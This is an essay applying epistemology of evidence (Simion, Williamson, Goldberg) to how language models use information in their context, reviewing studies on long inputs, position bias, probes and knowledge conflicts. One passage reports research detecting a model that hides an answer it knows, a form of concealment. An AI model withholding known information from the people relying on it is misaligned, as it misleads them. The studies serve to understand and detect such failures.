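Doing without positive norms also creates a problem, which Williamson illustrates with the Pyrrhonist, an extreme sceptic whose policy is never to believe anything. The Pyrrhonist complies with the norm to believe only what one knows, and with two related norms about being disposed to do so and acting as such a person would. Because he has no beliefs, he has none that are false, inconsistent or improbable on his evidence. In a passage that Simion quotes in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, Williamson remarks that non-sceptics may find "little to admire" in such self-imposed ignorance, especially when it concerns the needs of others.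 He concludes that there may be positive norms as well.

Simion objects to the view that people should suspend judgment whenever they lack knowledge. Suppose every expert tells a climate change denier that the climate is changing, but out of political bias he refuses to believe them and suspends judgment. He doesn't know that the climate is changing, since knowing it would require believing it. The rule therefore requires him to suspend judgment because of his own refusal to believe. Ichikawa likewise thinks that the norm against believing what one doesn't know explains one kind of epistemic mistake but can't plausibly explain the mistake of suspending judgment when one ought to believe.

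An argument from accuracy doesn't work against a thoroughgoing Pyrrhonist, who has no credences and so no squared error to compare with anyone else's. The racegoer who ignored the tip can be compared in this way, because a credence of 0.5 has a squared error.

Nelson can reply that the Pyrrhonist's failings are practical and moral. He will walk into furniture and let other people come to harm, which is enough to condemn his way of life. This reply works as long as something is at stake. But if the Pyrrhonist is sitting safely in front of a table, with nobody to look after, Nelson has to say that he is doing everything epistemic duty could require, while Simion has to say that he is failing at something even though no one will ever be worse off for it. Simion's answer seems more natural for a man who looks at a table and has no idea that it is there, but much less so for one who has never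 counted his haircuts.

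## When information in the context counts as available

The Duty to Believe covers only evidence that a thinker has. Suppose the nurse's note is on page 212 of the patient's record, the hospital's model receives the whole record, and its answer doesn't depend on the note. Either the model neglected some of its evidence, or it had less evidence than the surgeon supposed. Which is right depends on what it takes to have evidence, and philosophers disagree about that. To compare their accounts, it helps to assume for now that a model can have beliefs.

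### Four accounts of having evidence

Simion classes Richard Feldman's approach as internalist. On internalist accounts, something is your evidence only if your mind has access to it, for instance as a present experience or a memory you could call up. For people, this separates a page someone remembers from one lying unread on the desk. This test is harder to apply to a model, which computes keys and values for every token of the nurse's note and keeps using them while it writes. The model had the evidence if that counts as access, but if access means bringing something to mind, the ignored note is more like the unread page.

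Buckley draws a finer distinction with the example of Koplik spots, a sign of measles. A doctor who has never heard of the patient does not possess this evidence. A doctor who sees the spots but doesn't know what they mean possesses it only weakly, while one who sees them and knows what they mean possesses it robustly, even when she isn't thinking about it. A model that learned in training that amoxicillin is a penicillin has the medical knowledge that robust possession requires, but it also needs some internal state that represents the allergy as real.

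If evidence is only what a thinker knows, as Williamson holds, then the sentence the model ignored wasn't evidence for it, just as the table wasn't evidence for Alice. This is awkward because the more a model overlooks, the less evidence it is responsible for. One fix would be to count a fact as available if the thinker would know it once they believed it. Simion objects that this fails for a man whose whole outlook contradicts the fact, because his new belief would fit too badly with his others to be knowledge. The objection doesn't apply to the nurse's note, since nothing else in the record contradicts it and a model that came to believe it would know it. But the objection would apply if the context contradicted what the model had learned in training.

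Williamson also hints at another way to fix the account, which is to count evidence the thinker would have had with better habits of mind. Simion replies that a thinker with excellent habits can still fail once. Language models can fail in the same way. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model may use the note in one run and miss it in the next.

Sosa and Sylvan's requirement of competent uptake has a similar result, since a sentence the model ignores gives it no reason to believe anything. Their defenders could say that the model has the competence but something masks it, just as a vase is still fragile when pillows protect it. Simion rejects this defence for prejudiced people because their prejudice is inside them, unlike the pillows, which are outside the vase. The defence works better for models. If a model uses the nurse's note in a two-page record but overlooks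 it in a 400-page one, the surrounding text masks its competence, and that text is outside the model.

Simion's own account gives the strongest support for calling the ignored note evidence, because it makes evidence depend on what the thinker was in a position to know. Roughly, a thinker is in a position to know a fact if they have a knowledge-producing process that could easily take up that fact in thinkers of the same type. A thinker who would first have to open their eyes, turn around or phone someone is only in a position to *come to* know it.

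### Three limits on what is available

Simion restricts availability in three ways. The first is qualitative: some thinkers can't process some kinds of information or see what it supports. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult that its owner is home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son. Similarly, a scanned page is not available to a model that accepts only text, and information about an allergy is of little use to a model that can't connect it to the request.

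*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such connections with 125 pairs of facts and requests. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. With the fact in its context, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini handled 84% of the requests correctly. In some of the failures, the model may have been unable to make the connection, but in others it may have known the connection and failed to apply it.

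The second limit is on how many facts can be used at once. A person can take in any one of many things in view, but not all of them together. The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to this limit because it measures only how much text the model accepts.

The third limit is environmental. Simion contrasts a newspaper lying on the table with a letter hidden under the doormat. Nobody can read everything, and people expect to find written testimony in newspapers and not under doormats, so she thinks that, of the two, we ought to read only the newspaper. A model's environment is the text it receives, which people or software arrange. An allergy listed under the heading "Allergies" is like the newspaper, while one mentioned in a nurse's remark about an old dental visit is closer to the letter.

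How available a sentence is to a model depends partly on choices made by whoever writes the prompt. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) placed a document containing the answer at different positions among nine others. In an exploratory test of a small attention-based model, accuracy was 7 points higher when that document came first than when it came in the middle. A different prompt template reduced this advantage to half a point. A model without attention, which carries earlier text forward in a running summary, showed no such advantage until the researchers printed the question both before and after the documents. The advantage was then 10 points.

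### The same type of thinker

Simion refers to the thinker's type so that prejudice doesn't become an excuse. A sexist may be unable to believe what women tell him, but other adults with his cognitive capacities can, so he should. A language model's type is less obvious. If the type is as narrow as this model with this exact prompt, every failure could count as an inability, and no model would breach the norm. If the type includes all language models, even a very small model has to meet the standard set by the strongest ones.

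A reasonable middle course is to count two runs as the same type if they use the same trained parameters in the same mode, for instance both with step-by-step reasoning or both without. We can then test availability by keeping the context fixed and asking about the fact directly, as in the earlier question about which antibiotics to avoid. If the hospital's model answers "penicillins" and cites the nurse's note as the reason, it has a process that can use the note on page 212 of the same record.

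This test is lenient because the question itself points to the fact. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, compared direct questions with requests that depended on the same facts without asking for them. They used real group chats, where an assistant might have to write a travel reminder after the departure date had changed. The comparison covered 497 facts. Models that received the full chat history failed to use 15% to 27% of the facts they had recalled when asked directly.

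*We Are What We Remember* (2026) reports a similar finding about a system that plays characters in long conversations. In 64 of the 100 failed replies it audited, the model that wrote the reply had the fact it needed. Passing the direct test therefore shows that a model can use a fact, but not how easily it does so without a hint.

### Length and position

The direct question should also require the model to use the fact, not just repeat it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems,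 but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, and also when they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. At 30,000 masked tokens, the two small models in this test lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task. Larger commercial models mostly lost less than 10 points with blank filler, though a Claude model lost 67.6 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, so the evidence that models fail despite finding the passage comes from two small, older models.

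On Simion's account, a process can malfunction by taking in evidence and then failing to produce the belief it supports, so a model that recites the passage correctly may still be malfunctioning. But the masking result suggests that long inputs made these models worse at reasoning in general, which is different from neglecting a particular passage. The researchers also tried a remedy whose results fit this explanation, in which a model recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of another small model, Mistral 7B, from 35.5% to 66.7%.

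Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how much of a passage's benefit survives in a long input. If a model scores S₀ with no evidence, S₁ with only the relevant passages and S with the full context, the share of the benefit it recovers is

R = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀).

Xia placed the evidence at ten evenly spaced positions in artificial documents of different lengths. The average share recovered was:

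| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

When a search program first picked out a few relevant chunks, both Qwen models recovered essentially all the benefit at every length.

From 8,000 tokens on, the share roughly halves each time the length doubles. Software that silently dropped everything except the last 5,000 tokens would produce this pattern, with shares of about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16. Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens and expected a risk of truncation only near that limit, so the pattern may instead reflect a real bias toward recent text. But if software did cut the input, the models did not fail to use available information, because most of the passages never reached them. A log of how many tokens each model processed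 would show whether this happened. The drop did not appear on Xia's more realistic questions, which required combining several passages. On those questions, the same three models did better with the full context than with the chunks the search program had picked.

The position of a passage in the context used to matter more than it does now. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, which could easily be due to chance with 500 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model,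 had a gap of 6.8 points. DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 points in Arabic, so position can matter more outside English even for a large model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made DeepSeek's accuracy more uniform across positions.

However, finding one answer among 20 documents is fairly easy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a mathematics problem among 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end and 8% when they came in the middle. Three of four newer models from various companies stayed within 6 points of their accuracy at the end. But when the surrounding problems came without solutions, all four lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the context.

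That last result is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the researchers moved the task itself, and it may be unclear which of many unanswered problems to answer. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems. Those models had evidently processed the middle of the input but answered the wrong question. When unrelated prose surrounded the problem, three of the five stayed within 4 points at every length.

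Models don't always do worst with information in the middle of the context. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest in the middle, but most models filled in missing sentences best there. *MGAL* attributes this exception to superficial cues. A literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also concludes that the effect of position varies with the model, input length and task.

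### Ten facts from 400 pages

Suppose a model receives a 400-page record with five usable facts on each page, and it can reliably use any ten of these 2,000 facts in one answer. If the surgeon asked about each fact separately, the model would pass the direct test every time, but it still couldn't use more than ten facts at once. The test has to require the model to use many facts together, or it will greatly overstate what the model can do.

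There are about 2.8 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten facts from 2,000, but under Simion's rule that the easiest facts to take up come first, only the ten most available make up the model's evidence. The other 1,990 aren't evidence for the model, so it breaches no duty by leaving them out.

If a model strongly favours the beginning and end of its input, the ten facts that count as available would come from the first and last pages. The nurse's note on page 212 would not be among them, so the model would have an excuse for missing it. Worse, a developer could reduce a model's duties by making it even less sensitive to the middle. Simion can answer the parallel worry about prejudice by pointing out that other people with the same capacities do listen to women. That answer doesn't help here, because every copy of the model has the same bias.

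Perhaps we should accept the excuse for a weak model and blame whoever gave it 400 pages. The ranking has a different problem with a strong model. If position makes almost no difference, hundreds of facts may be about equally available, and "the most available facts win" doesn't pick out any ten of them. Williamson raised a similar worry with Simion, who suspects that differences in features such as distance, brightness and complexity would break most ties. Where they don't, as with simple truths of arithmetic, she allows that which facts the thinker should attend to may depend on other norms. For a model with no position bias, this exception could become the usual case. The model should then attend to the allergy because of what the surgeon needs. That is the right result, but the reason for it would be practical, as Nelson said it must be.

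A better version of Simion's reply would rank facts by how easily the model can use them given the question. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, so a question about antibiotics may well make an allergy note easier to use, wherever it appears. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a fact was more likely to affect a reply when the request shared its wording. The page number matters much less on this ranking, and the severity of the allergy doesn't affect it, though practical interests still determine which question the surgeon asks. The ranking gives a less certain verdict on the original request for a one-page summary, which didn't mention antibiotics.

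### Facts that a search would have found

Suppose instead that the allergy is recorded only in a pharmacy database, which the model could search but doesn't. On Simion's account, the model is in a position to come to know about the allergy but not in a position to know about it. In her paper on the duty to believe, she takes no stand on whether facts of this kind can create epistemic duties. Feldman thinks that whether to look for more evidence depends on a person's options and concerns, and he calls these "prudential or moral matters, not strictly epistemic matters".

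Sanford Goldberg argues that evidence a person should have had can make their belief unjustified. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Simion, 2024) illustrates this with a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and hasn't kept up with the research showing that bacteria do. Patients and colleagues legitimately expect a doctor to know the literature, so on Goldberg's view the doctor's belief is unjustified even though the doctor has never seen the evidence against it.

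A hospital could similarly expect anyone who summarises a record to check the pharmacy database. If the model wrote "no known allergies" without checking, Goldberg could call the belief behind that statement unjustified. If the summary didn't mention allergies, the model might have no belief to criticise.

Simion objects that social expectations can be bad. In a society that expected people to disbelieve victims of sexual assault, Goldberg's account might permit everyone to ignore their testimony. The hospital case raises a milder version of this problem, since a hospital that wanted only quick summaries could lower the epistemic standard by expecting less. Simion also argues that Goldberg's account treats Greg, the detective who never found the evidence, like Dave, who found it and couldn't believe it, because both disappoint the people relying on them. The same objection applies to language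 models, since the account would treat a model that never searches the database like one that searches it and ignores the result.

Whether a fact is in the context or in a database makes a large practical difference. In the macaron benchmark, Li and colleagues also tested six memory systems that had to retrieve each fact from records of earlier conversations stored outside the context. When users asked about the facts directly, the best system recalled all of them. But no system handled more than 14.4% of the indirect requests correctly, compared with 84% when the fact was in the context. These systems mostly search for stored text that resembles the request, and "tree-nut allergy" doesn't closely resemble "macaron recipe". No system delivered the fact to the model for more than 12% of the indirect requests, so in most cases the model couldn't have ignored it.

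The direct test therefore has to keep the context fixed. Asking "What am I allergic to?" makes the software fetch the allergy record, so the model passes even though the record was missing from the context when the user asked for the recipe. When the researchers instead always kept a user profile in the context, the model handled 68.8% of the indirect requests correctly.

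## What it is for a model to take information up

Even when a fact is in the context, a model can lose it at four different stages. Suppose again that the nurse's note on page 212 reaches the hospital's model and the summary doesn't mention penicillin. Any of these could have happened:

- The model doesn't encode the fact. The nurse wrote "PCN: hives, throat swelling", and a weak model forms no internal state that represents an allergy to penicillin.
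- The model encodes the fact, but the fact doesn't influence the answer. Some internal state represents the allergy, yet the model would have written the same summary if the note had been blank.
- The model weighs the fact and overrides it. The note counts for something, but the model discounts it because penicillin labels are often wrong.
- The fact shapes the model's view, but the model leaves it unsaid. If the surgeon asked about antibiotics, the model would warn against amoxicillin, but it spends its one page on the patient's heart.

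The surgeon sees the same summary in each case, but the norm of uptake treats the cases differently. If the model never encodes the allergy, or encodes it without effect, it has failed to take the fact up. If the model overrides the allergy, the fact still had an influence, and whether the model breached the norm depends on whether it had good reason to discount the fact. A model that takes the allergy up but doesn't mention it hasn't breached the norm, however badly it serves the surgeon.

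Long inputs make it harder for a fact to get from the note to the place where the model writes its answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this partly to attention, which divides a fixed total weight among all tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score of s and each of the other n − 1 tokens has a score of zero. The relevant token's weight is then eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1), so it needs a score of ln(n − 1) to get half the total. That score is about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 12.2 for 200,000. If the score stays at 6.9 while the record grows from 1,000 tokens to 200,000, the weight falls from a half to about 0.5%.

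Simion writes much more about evidence that people fail to take in than about evidence they take in and then process badly. Flores, in *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, a review of Simion's 2024 book, calls this a gap. For example, someone may take in a study that contradicts their politics but then look for reasons to distrust its authors and think up other explanations for its results. People also miss connections between facts they know because their computing power is limited, and they differ in how much evidence they require before they change their minds.

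The case of Dave, the detective who can't believe that his friend the butler is guilty, partly answers Flores. Dave has all the evidence, and Simion still counts his failure as a malfunction. But her principle doesn't settle how much reinterpretation is legitimate, and Flores points out that a good alternative explanation does weaken the support that a study gives to a hypothesis. This gap matters more for language models than for people, because every token in the context enters a model's computation. Only a failure to encode information closely resembles Alice's failure to see the table, and all the other failures happen after encoding.

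### Comparing answers with and without the passage

The simplest test of influence doesn't require looking inside the model. Take a question q, an answer a, and a context C that contains a passage s, and compare the probability of the answer with and without the passage:

U = P(a | q, C) − P(a | q, C without s)

Suppose the surgeon asks whether the patient can have amoxicillin. With the nurse's note in the record, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90. Without the note it gives 0.15, so U is 0.75. If the two probabilities were 0.16 and 0.15, U would be 0.01, and the note would have almost no influence on this answer.

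A similar method works for longer texts. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) measures how far the log-probability of each sentence in an existing answer drops when the context is empty or lacks one chunk. An omission leaves no sentence to score, so a researcher would have to supply the missing sentence, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin", and measure how probable it was at that point in the summary.

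The measure fails when the model is already nearly certain. Suppose the record includes a leaflet saying that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the surgeon asks whether it is. The model learned this in training, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 without the leaflet and 0.99 with it. U is 0.01, the same as for the ignored note, even if the model processed the leaflet perfectly.

One remedy, from *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), is to divide the change by the largest possible change. Here that gives 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, which looks more substantial. But the score is sensitive to small differences in probability. If the probability with the leaflet had been 0.985, the score would have been only 0.25.

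Swapping in a passage that supports a different answer works better. If the leaflet instead classed amoxicillin as a macrolide (another family of antibiotics) and the probability of "yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.30, the difference of 0.69 would show that the leaflet can influence the answer. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for how models use context, includes such conflicting passages and scores a model 1 if it gives the answer the passage supports. With irrelevant passages, it scores the model 1 for keeping its original answer.

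But a model that keeps answering "yes" may have processed the false leaflet and rightly rejected it, so a low score under a swap can mean that the model overrode the information rather than failed to take it up. This ambiguity arises when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training, and facts about individual patients largely avoid it. If a researcher changes "penicillin" to "latex" in the nurse's note, the model has learned nothing in training about this patient that could contradict either version.

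Repeated facts cause another problem. If the allergy appears on both page 212 and page 305, deleting either mention may change nothing, even though the model would miss the allergy if both were gone. The question matters too, since a note that doesn't affect the summary may still greatly affect the answer to a direct question about antibiotics.

### Models and Bayesian confirmation

Evidence should also move a thinker in the right direction. Bayesians say that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, which is also Simion's condition for being evidence. It disconfirms the hypothesis if it lowers the probability, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against these three definitions. They asked questions with and without various passages, and measured the models'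 accuracy and confidence. For GPT-4o on 200 science questions, with the model stating its own confidence, the averages were:

| Passage in the context | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Conflicting explanation | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 0.861 | 70% |
| Right answer for bad reasons | 0.902 | 88% |

Correct explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, as confirmation requires. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence, though they should have changed nothing. They affected GPT-3.5 more, reducing its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Passages from a completely different field had less effect than passages from the same field.

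The oddest result is in the last row of the table, where the passages reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. GPT-4o got many more questions right with these passages than with no passage, yet it reported slightly less confidence. The passages evidently influenced its answers, but its stated confidence didn't reflect that.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models satisfy the confirmation condition but not the other two. But their test of disconfirmation is weak because it averages the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. In their illustration, a model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9, then reads a misleading passage and answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. The average drops by only 0.1, but if the confidences behave like probabilities, the model's confidence in "mitochondria" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 or less, which is strong disconfirmation.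 A better test would hold the hypothesis fixed, as U does.

### What probes can show

Comparing answers can show that a fact had no influence, but not whether the model encoded it. To find out, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. For example, a researcher could run the model on many patient records, some listing a penicillin allergy and some not. At a chosen layer and position, the model's state is a list of numbers h. The researcher fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for patients with the allergy and low for the others, then tests the probe on new records. If it works, the allergy is decodable from the model's states.

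A model may not use a fact that can be decoded from its internal states. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Probes could recover nearly everything about the scene from the models' internal states, including details irrelevant to the answer, such as the sphere's material and the number of objects in the background. Likewise, a successful probe for the allergy would show that the note had left a trace, but the model might not use that trace when it answers.

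The trace is unsurprising. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's states contain no information that was absent from its input. The important question is how the model organises and uses that information, and the paper reviews earlier work on how to answer it. Hewitt and Liang introduced controls for probes that are powerful enough to learn almost any labels. Elazar and colleagues removed a piece of information from the internal states and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, which is a much more direct test of use.

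Failing to decode a fact from a model's internal states doesn't prove that it is absent, either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's study of 72 task-model pairs. In five of them, adding a vector to the internal states steered the model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer there.

### Do models know more than they tell?

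The best-known claim that models encode facts from their context without using them comes from Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They gave small models either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents, and asked a question that only one pair or document could answer. They trained a probe at each layer to predict that item's position from the model's state at the last token. For the identifiers, the best layer's probe was almost perfect, even when the model answered wrongly. For the documents, the best probe was consistently more accurate than the model's answers. They called this "know but don't tell".

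This is better evidence than the decoded background objects, because the position of the relevant document isn't written anywhere in the input. The model must have matched the question to the document to represent its position. But in the hospital, such a probe would output "page 212" and not the answer, "penicillin", and Lu and colleagues accept that a model might locate a document without being able to use it. They also compared the probes only with the model's final text, and the probabilities behind that text could have contained more information.

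Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, checked those probabilities in a different task. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its internal states ranked a valid conclusion above a corrupted one 96% of the time. Much of this information was also in the model's output, since the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. The model favoured "yes" so heavily that even the conclusions with the lowest scores got a "yes". Changing a single number, the cut-off for answering "yes", raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the output scores was 7.6 points in this model and only 0.8 in one with 8 billion parameters.

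In their controls, a probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly with the premises removed, because many corrupted conclusions sounded less plausible. For conclusions that reversed who did what to whom, accuracy was 59% without the premises and 92% with them, so the model had clearly used the premises in those cases.

These results show a case between idle information and full uptake. The premises moved the probabilities in the right direction, so U would have been above zero, but the model's answer never changed. If the nurse's note made "yes" slightly less likely but the model still answered "yes, amoxicillin is safe", the note would not help a surgeon who saw only that answer.

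Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reached a similar conclusion about multiple-choice questions. Using 50 labelled questions, they found the average difference between a model's internal states for correct and incorrect answers, and used it to pick answers to new questions. Across three knowledge benchmarks and 12 models, this method scored 3.4 to 26 points lower than the best method based on the model's output in all 36 comparisons. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it did better for 11 of the 12 models. Most of that advantage seems to come from the wording of the answers, since the method worked nearly as well without the questions.

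These two papers show that a gap between a probe and a model's final text is poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers have also checked the output probabilities. They don't refute the 2024 finding, because neither repeated Lu and colleagues' experiment, and Armstrong and colleagues tested knowledge from training, not facts in a context. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that internal states might add little because an answer's correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

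Deliberate silence may be different. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. The method used the internal states of eight models to identify which of several candidate answers each model recognised as correct. Its accuracy was 70% to 87%, compared with 25% for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and dropped when researchers had removed the knowledge. This study also concerns knowledge from training, but its method could help distinguish a summariser that encoded the allergy but didn't mention it from one that never encoded it.

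### Recognising a flaw and using the source anyway

A model may also detect that evidence is bad and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One analyst disagreed with the other sources and cited statistics that could not be right. In one version, the analyst reported a customer retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

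When the models received only the retention claim, with instructions to review the statistics, all six identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. The best model caught a subtler flaw, an impossibly small p-value in a marketing study, only 23% of the time.

To measure how far a model relied on the analyst in the full chat, the researchers used

R = (y − c) / (a − c),

where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the others. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In one run, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst reported 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning and then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an R of 0.82 to 0.91. Overall, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of methods increased reliance on the analyst by about 74% as much as adding valid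 ones did. Impossible statistics should not have increased it at all.

Probes of two models suggest why. They could tell valid from impossible statistics when the claim appeared alone, but were close to chance when it appeared in the chat. Pradhan and Goley describe the signal as suppressed, but a simpler explanation is that the models usually never computed it. The chat doesn't state that the interval is impossible, so a model has to work that out, and it may not do so unless asked. On this reading, the models encoded the numbers but missed what followed from them, which is one of the failures Flores says Simion neglects. This explanation doesn't cover the Sonnet run, in which the model noticed the problem and relied on the analyst anyway.

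The comparison also changed two things at once, because the models were asked to check statistics only when they saw the claim alone. The researchers therefore added instructions to the chat, including a checklist naming the exact flaws. They report that this made the models sceptical of all the statistics, and that no model learned to distrust only the bad ones. However, their figures show that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 did distinguish good evidence from bad to some extent, although both also became too suspicious of the good evidence. For GPT-5.4, the checklist lowered R by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drops were 0.39 and 0.18.

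A high detection rate can overstate how well a model recognises fabrications. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, models that saw one news article at a time flagged 92% to 100% of the fabricated ones, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine ones. If a model flags nearly half of all genuine articles, its flagging a fake is weak evidence that it recognised the fake, so relying on that article in its forecast is less damning.

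*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested a restriction that needs no calculation. Models were given short scenes that stated which characters had access to which information, but they still often let characters use remarks they hadn't heard. Mistral-Small-24B almost never let a character use speech in a language the character didn't understand, yet it repeated unheard remarks in most replies, even though the scenes stated both limits.

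Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, studied whether models give safer advice after noticing a contradiction. In their simulated conversations about health, finance and other high-stakes subjects, each turn added retrieved documents, some of them misleading. The model had to reconcile the conflict in the third turn and make a recommendation in the fourth. Automated judges overestimated danger by a factor of two to four, so the human ratings are a better guide. By those ratings, four models gave dangerous recommendations almost equally often whether or not they had acknowledged a contradiction, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points.

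The explanation for this is less well supported. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models represent the danger internally but fail to act on it. Their main evidence is a probe that predicted dangerous recommendations with 64.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It worked best at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have picked up little more than the subject of the conversation. The models also attended more to words such as "however" when they gave dangerous advice, but this doesn't show what they did with those words. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

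When the researchers told one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, that it could express uncertainty, the share of its recommendations that human raters judged dangerous fell from 15% to 8%, and it didn't wrongly refuse more often. The instruction added no new evidence, so some of the model's dangerous advice came from how it used the documents it already had.

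## Retrieved documents and stated facts

The nurse's note concerned a patient the hospital's model could not have learned about in training. Often, though, a model receives a document that contradicts what it learned in training. This is one kind of knowledge conflict, and it comes up constantly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the model's context. As in the case of the false leaflet about amoxicillin, a model that keeps its trained answer may have ignored the document or rightly rejected it.

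### How context and training compete

Suppose a user writes in a prompt that Lyon is the capital of France, then asks what the capital of France is. To answer, the model has to bring information to the last position in the sequence, where it picks the next word. Attention heads, the attention operations that each layer runs in parallel, do much of this. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored heads by how much they contributed to the answer in the prompt and to the competing answer learned in training. It calls the top 5% for the first "context heads" and the top 5% for the second "memory heads". Both kinds are in the middle and later layers, and the conflict arises where the model combines their outputs.

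Switching off a model's memory heads may not reliably make it follow its context, because heads can switch roles from one prompt to another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model from 2024, false claims about world capitals, either as a single sentence or with a coherent paragraph of supporting detail, and switched off one head at a time. In the single-sentence prompts, they picked out the four heads whose removal did most to make the false answer more likely. In the paragraph prompts, removing two of those four made the false answer less likely. For one head, the change was +0.13 with the single sentence and −0.17 with the paragraph.

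Repairs can also interfere with each other. With the paragraphs in its context, the model gave the true capital a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on what earlier layers pass to it. If so, knowing which heads were active isn't enough to show that a model ignored a document.

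A model's overall leaning may be easier to control than its individual heads. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared four models' internal states on a question alone and on the same question after a false passage. The average difference is a list of numbers v. They added a multiple of it to the model's state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model's answer towards what it learned in training, and a negative α pushes it towards the context. On one set of questions with false passages, a positive α raised the share of questions where Gemma-2-9B gave its trained answer from 32.8% to 80.9%, and a negative α raised the share where it gave the passage's answer from 52.6% to 65.4%. The same v also improved the models' use of retrieved documents, conversation histories and written rules.

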